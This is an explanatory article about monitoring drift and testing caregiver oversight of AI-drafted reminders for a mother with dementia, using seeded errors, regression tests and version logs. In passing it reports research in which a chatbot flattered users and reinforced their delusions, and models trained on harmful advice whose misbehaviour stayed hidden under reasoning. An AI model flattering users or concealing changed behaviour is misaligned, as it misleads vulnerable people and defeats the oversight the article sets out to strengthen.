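A clone may also be less like the relative than families expect. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026), 17 students rated an animated character that spoke in their lecturer's cloned voice, and 65 people rated one that spoke in the cloned voice of an online creator they followed. Many listeners in the second study mentioned recognising the voice, often adding that it wasn't quite right. In both studies, little of the speaker's personality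 carried over to the character. Neither study involved dementia or phone calls, and the stiff animation put some people off. Still, Luis's mother might recognise his voice and wonder why he sounds so unlike himself. Both of them should agree to the clone while she is able to, and he should be able to withdraw his voice later. KindredMind deletes everything when the caregiver closes the account.

Thomas recommends that caregivers call the service themselves first, pretend to be their relative and "throw it curve balls". This test call is the closest thing to approving a draft, because Luis can hear how the system responds and change the facts or limits before his mother uses it. But he can only try remarks he thinks of. Testing concern flags on invented answers has the same weakness.

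Luis will learn more from his mother's first real calls. KindredMind gives caregivers a summary with notes on the person's mood and anything they need to do, but it never keeps a recording of the person's voice. That protects his mother's privacy, but if the summary describes her as calm, Luis can't listen to the call to check.

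## Detecting drift and testing whether approval still works

An arrangement that Luis tests carefully in January may work badly by June. By then his mother may remember less, the company may have switched to another model, and Luis may be reading drafts less carefully before he approves them. Each change can be too small to notice on any one day. Engineers call this kind of gradual change "drift".

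### Five sources of drift

| What changes | Sign | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's condition | More "I don't know", longer silences, more refusals | Once a month, sit with the person while they answer a few questions |
| The facts behind the context profile | Drafts mention a sold car or a neighbour who has moved | Reread the profile on a fixed date and after any big event |
| The stored examples, which pile up or conflict | Drafts repeat one wording, or mix old and new routines | Draft the same reminders with and without the examples |
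| The supplier's model | Many drafts change in length, tone or type at once | Rerun a fixed set of reminders and compare the results |
| How closely the caregiver reads | More unedited approvals, less time per draft | Insert seeded errors, which are faulty drafts that the system never delivers |

The same sign can have several causes. Suppose Luis's mother starts answering "I don't know". Her memory may have got worse, or a new model may have begun drafting questions like "Did you put the shopping away?" instead of questions about something she can see. Luis can try a question she used to answer easily. If she still answers it easily, the drafts are the more likely cause. If she can't, better wording may not help much.

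### When the supplier changes the model

A company that makes a reminder app usually rents its model from a supplier, which can change the model without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, run under the same model name and through the same programming interface, in which a simulated user voiced delusions or conspiracy theories. In August, behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions outweighed behaviour such as pushing back by about ten to one. In October the ratio was roughly the reverse. That was an improvement, but a company that had tested an app using this model in August would have been running a model that behaved quite differently by October.

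The same researchers found that the model behaved differently on ChatGPT's website than through the programming interface. A test for Luis's household should therefore go through the app he uses.

Suppliers announce some model changes in advance. They retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), so a family that uses an app for several years should expect several replacements. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends choosing a fixed version where the supplier offers one, which lets the app's developer decide when to switch.

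A model update can raise average accuracy and still make a particular reminder worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of small open models. Average accuracy rose each time, but some answers went from right to wrong. One older model correctly gave the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor answered "howler monkey". No single signal, including the model's own confidence, reliably predicted which answers would get worse. The tests covered quiz questions, maths and code, which all have correct answers to check against. Household questions have no such answers, so these errors would be harder to find. A new model could write better questions about meals but replace a question about the stove knob with one about the pan, and its average score could still rise.

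The usual remedy is a regression test, which reruns old cases to see whether anything has got worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model or prompt changes. For reminders, the set could include the cases of the laundry basket, the trip to the GO station and the walk with Sam, plus about 20 reminders from each household that agrees to take part.

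Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, add written requirements for each type of risk and a rule that blocks an update until it meets them. A reminder company could require every question about the stove to mention the knob, and refuse to switch models if one draft failed. In a small trial with 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models, results stayed stable for some types of task and got worse for others. One function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day. They suspected an unannounced update, but model output also varies by chance, and one failure isn't enough to tell which was the cause.

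*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares a model with itself before comparing it with a changed version. Kaplan trained two small models on harmful medical advice to change their behaviour. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't move, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. One model could reason before it answered. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. App companies sometimes turn reasoning down to save money, so they should test the setting that households get.

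For results that fall into a few categories, such as concern flags, *RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the result a version gives for a test case x, so D is the share of cases where the two versions disagree. Suppose the company stores 60 answers like "What laundry?" and has the old model rate them twice. The two runs disagree on three answers, so chance alone produces a D of about 5%. The new model then disagrees with the old one on 12, or 20%. Someone should read all 12, because D doesn't show which version is right. If the new model rates the missed call to radiology as high concern, that change is an improvement.

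D is less useful for drafts, since two versions can both produce a question but only one of the questions may be good. The company can check drafts against its written requirements and show Luis only the pairs that differ in an important way. If five of his 20 reminders had such differences, he could choose the better question in each pair in about two minutes.

### Keeping the profile and examples current

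Luis's model has all his edits and his mother's answers, but current models aren't very good at using such information to update a profile themselves. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on six months of conversations with simulated users whose preferences sometimes changed after a life event. The users mentioned the event but not the new preference. For instance, one liked philosophical discussion until she became a chief executive, then wanted direct advice.

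The 25 models had to choose which of five replies suited the user now. The best model was right 52.8% of the time. When they were wrong, all 25 chose the reply that fitted the user's old preference more often than if they had picked among the wrong replies at random. The test included only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history, so these scores probably understate everyday performance.

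Two of the newest models were 11 to 22 points more accurate when one added sentence stated the change. This is the most useful result for Luis, who should write "She now has her meals delivered" in the profile rather than rely on the model to infer it from three edits about the oven.

Li and colleagues also asked 160 people to rate their preferences before and after planned events in their lives. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most events therefore changed little, and the answer to a question such as "Does this change anything in the profile?" would usually be no. But dementia probably makes changes more frequent, and the question takes only a few seconds to answer after a hospital stay or a move.

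Some preferences fade without any triggering event, as did 13% of those tracked over time in *PersonaMem-v3* (2026). In a test of expired short-term preferences, the best system still relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *HyperTrace* by keeping five possible plain-language explanations of what a user wants and giving more weight to those that predict the user's choices. On one set of real conversations, this method predicted about 61% of later choices, compared with 54% for the best alternative.

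In Luis's app, one explanation might be "She wants shorter questions in the evening" and another "She now needs shorter questions all day". He could read and correct both. The researchers didn't test people with dementia, though, and his mother may prefer a question that she can no longer answer reliably.

Stored examples need expiry dates for similar reasons. "Is the milk in the fridge?" becomes a bad example once a delivery service starts putting the food away. Keeping too many examples may also reduce accuracy. In *PACIFIC* (2026), raising the number of stored preferences in the prompt from 5 to 25 lowered accuracy from 61.75% to 59.5%. The drop is small, but the result doesn't support keeping everything. An example could expire after three months unless Luis renews it, and immediately if he changes the reminder it came from.

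### What a rising approval rate means

Suppose Luis's unedited approval rate rises from 60% to 95% in six months. The company would like to think that its drafts have improved. But the rate depends both on how many drafts need changing and on how many of those Luis changes. If he leaves all the good drafts alone, then:

unedited approval rate = 1 − (share of drafts that need changing × share of those he changes)

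The part in brackets was 0.40 at the start and is now 0.05. If Luis originally changed 70% of the drafts that needed it, then 57% of all drafts needed changing. This is far above the 5% of faulty drafts in the earlier calculation because it includes wording that he merely disliked. Here are two ways to get from there to 95%:

| | Drafts that need changing | Share of those he changes | Unedited approval rate |
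| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 57% | 70% | 60% |
| Later, with better drafts | 7% | 70% | 95% |
| Later, with less reading | 57% | 9% | 95% |

A high rate of unchanged approval may reflect both good drafts and careless reading, because a long run of good drafts encourages careless reading. Time spent per draft doesn't distinguish the two, since good drafts also take less time to approve. There is also no normal rate to compare with. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living*, by Gangaraju and colleagues, the 14 experts sent a suggested reply unchanged in about 46% of turns, but they had four suggestions to choose from.

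The company can use seeded errors to tell the two explanations apart because it already knows those drafts are faulty. If Luis catches as many of these errors as he did in January, the drafts have probably improved, but if he now approves nearly all of the faulty drafts, he has stopped reading them.

### What airports found with fake threats

Airports have used the same idea for years. Software inserts an image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer presses the alarm button. After a correct alarm, the software shows that the image was fake, and the officer has to inspect the bag again without it.

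*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 officers at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags contained a fake. The officers knew the software was monitoring them, so the method doesn't depend on secrecy.

The researchers also had results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An officer's odds of passing these tests rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in their fake-threat score. But officers found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fakes. Luis's catch rate on seeded errors is therefore better for tracking changes in his performance over time than for estimating how many real errors he catches.

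Scores also rose over the four years, but the data couldn't show whether the officers had improved or had come to recognise the fakes. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Luis would learn to recognise a fake much sooner if the app kept asking about the same sold car.

Some fakes also look artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 officers on 600 images. About one image in six looked wrong, for example because a bomb lay at a different angle from everything else in the tray. Badly aligned items were easier to find, but without them the overall miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A clumsy seeded draft could matter more in a household. If the model's real drafts are always polite and the fake is rude, Luis can catch it without thinking about the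 question.

Neither study tested whether fake threats make officers better at finding real ones. Officers' working conditions also differ greatly from a caregiver's. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets officers inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time. They are trained professionals, and in the airport study they saw an average of 345 fakes every six months, while a caregiver might see 26.

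### Seeding errors in one household

Suppose Luis catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, or 70%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a percentage, gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. He could be missing anywhere from about one in seven such errors to about half of them.

Twenty fake drafts are still enough to detect a severe decline. If he later catches 2 of 20, the new interval is about 3% to 30%, well below the first. A moderate decline is harder to detect. A fall from 14 to 10 could easily be chance, and his score would have to drop to about 6 before chance became an unlikely explanation. If he caught 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%, but few families would put up with 100 fake drafts.

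The total can also look acceptable when Luis is missing most errors of one kind. He might catch all ten drafts that mention something false, such as the car, but only four of the ten that ask about the wrong object, such as the question about the shopping bags. He would still score 14 of 20. The app should report the two kinds separately, even though ten of each is a very small number. It should count an error as caught only if Luis removed it, not just because he edited the draft.

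If Luis reviewed two new drafts a day and the app showed him fakes at the airport's rate of 2.9%, he would need nearly a year to see 20 of them. At one fake a week, he would need 20 weeks. If each weekly fake took 20 seconds to read, they would add about 17 minutes of reading a year, or perhaps twice that if he then had to review a real draft in place of each fake.

The emotional burden of these tests may be greater than the time they take. A tired caregiver who approves a bad question about the stove, and then learns it was a test, could feel humiliated or frightened. The screen could then say, "This was a practice draft. Your mother did not see it. The question asked about the pan, but the burner could still be on." Airports can send officers with low scores for more training, and some penalise them, but a company shouldn't do either to a son caring for his mother. If Luis's score falls,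 the company should send him fewer drafts or improve the screen, and it shouldn't use the score to blame him for a harmful message.

Luis should agree to the practice drafts beforehand and be able to stop them without losing the app. He needs to know that they will appear, but not when. His mother should have a say too, because the drafts use details of her life, and she may not want the company to invent mistakes about her late husband.

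A practice draft must never be sent, whatever Luis chooses. The safest design keeps practice drafts out of the delivery queue, so that tapping Approve only records his decision. They also have to stay out of the example set, the profile and the stock of reusable questions, or the system could learn from fake messages. After each practice draft, Luis reviews the real one. If he closes the app before doing so, his mother gets the plain reminder.

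### A routine for the household and the company

The company should do most of the work, since few caregivers want to run regression tests. Nobody seems to have tested a routine like this one with families:

| When | Company | Caregiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After any change to the model, prompt or settings | Reruns the fixed set several times before switching, and keeps the old version ready | Chooses between old and new questions that differ in an important way |
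| Every month | Reruns the set even if the supplier has announced nothing | Watches the person answer a few questions |
| Every three months | Lists expired examples and profile facts nobody has confirmed | Renews, corrects or deletes them |
| After a hospital stay, a move or a bereavement | Pauses reusable questions on affected topics | Updates the profile before restarting them |
| About once a week, with consent | Inserts one seeded error | Reviews it like any other draft |

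A version log links problems found by these checks to changes in the system. For each draft, it should record the date and time, the model's name and settings, the prompt, and the versions of the profile and example set. The date is essential because, as with ChatGPT-5, a model can change while its name stays the same. If the "I don't know" answers began on 4 March and the model changed on 3 March, the company can investigate that change first.

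The family should also agree on stopping conditions at the start, while everyone is calm. Without them, each month's decline looks small enough to tolerate. The two caregivers who helped Lai and colleagues design the Toronto process pointed out that dementia worsens at varying rates, which leaves open when such a tool no longer helps. Reasonable conditions might be:

- **Stop a topic** as soon as the person refuses it or a question about it causes distress.
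- **Stop using answers as evidence about a risky task** after one confident yes that turns out to be false.
- **Stop follow-up questions altogether** if the person can't answer simple ones about visible things with the caregiver beside them.
- **Stop sending AI drafts** if the caregiver's catch rate collapses, or if a seeded error or an unapproved draft reaches the person.
- **Pause the system** if the caregiver is ill, or if running it takes more time than it saves for a month.

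These thresholds are a matter of judgement. One false yes is a strict limit, but a family that relies on answers about a gas burner can't safely wait for 20. If Luis has given up his lunchtime phone call because the tablet displays a question about the stove, he has to start phoning again the day the messages stop.

### A trial with three kinds of message

Even a household that passes all these checks might have done just as well without AI. To find out, researchers could randomly assign families to three groups. In the first, caregivers write every follow-up question. In the second, a model drafts the questions and caregivers approve, edit or replace them. In the third, the drafts go out without review. Comparing the last two groups would show what approval adds, and comparing the first two would show whether drafting saves caregivers any work. A fourth group that gets only plain reminders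 would be worth adding, because follow-up questions might do more harm than good.

Sending messages that no caregiver has reviewed raises an ethical problem because they could harm the recipients. The trial should exclude messages about stoves, medicines and other dangerous subjects, and a safety monitor should read the remaining unreviewed drafts and block any that could cause serious harm. Each blocked draft would count as a failure for the group receiving unreviewed messages. Otherwise, the monitor's screening would make those messages look safer than they are.

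The main outcome could be whether the person's answer matches what happened, so someone has to check, for example by looking in the fridge. Researchers should also record confusion, distress, refusals and completed tasks, and ask the person what they think of the questions. For caregivers, they should measure strain, false reassurance, and the total time spent writing, reviewing, phoning and visiting. A system that saves 10 minutes of phoning but adds 15 minutes of reviewing hasn't saved the caregiver time. The person may know from the label who wrote a message, but whoever checks the answer doesn't need to know.

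The trial wouldn't have to be very large. If 80% of answers were true in one group and 90% in another, researchers would need about 200 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But answers from the same person tend to resemble one another, which raises the number needed. If each household supplied 20 answers and the correlation between them was 0.1, the required number would grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Each group would then need about 29 households, so a trial with three groups would need 87 households and researchers would have to check more than 1,700 answers.

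The trial would still be too small to rule out rare but serious harm. Even if none of 580 approved messages caused serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 190. The trial should also last at least six months, because caregivers may read drafts carefully for only the first few weeks. Practice drafts in the approval group would show whether that happens.

### What simulated people can test

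Before any of this, a company can try its system on people simulated by a language model. Fourteen experts, only one of them a family caregiver, used the simulator by Gangaraju and colleagues and rated the realism of its behaviour at an average of about 3.5 to 4 out of 5 across 112 turns. They commented on 20 turns. In nine turns the simulated person handled the task implausibly, for example by planning several steps that were beyond someone at that stage. In five the person was too compliant, and in five the language was too fluent.

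A system could do well with a person who answers clearly and follows the tablet's prompts. Luis's mother might tap Done to dismiss a prompt.

Simulation is better suited to testing the software. A simulated person can refuse a question, pause for 12 seconds, talk about something else or say "What laundry?" thousands of times without upsetting anyone. The company can check that a refusal ends the topic, that practice drafts never reach the tablet and that the plain reminder appears when Luis doesn't respond. It can also rerun the same conversations after a model update.

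The simulation can include false answers if the program keeps track of the facts separately from the conversation. The company could set the burner to "on", have the simulated person say it is off without looking in 30% of cases, and count how often the app reports the stove as off. But the 30% is an assumption, and the company can only measure the real rate by visiting real kitchens.
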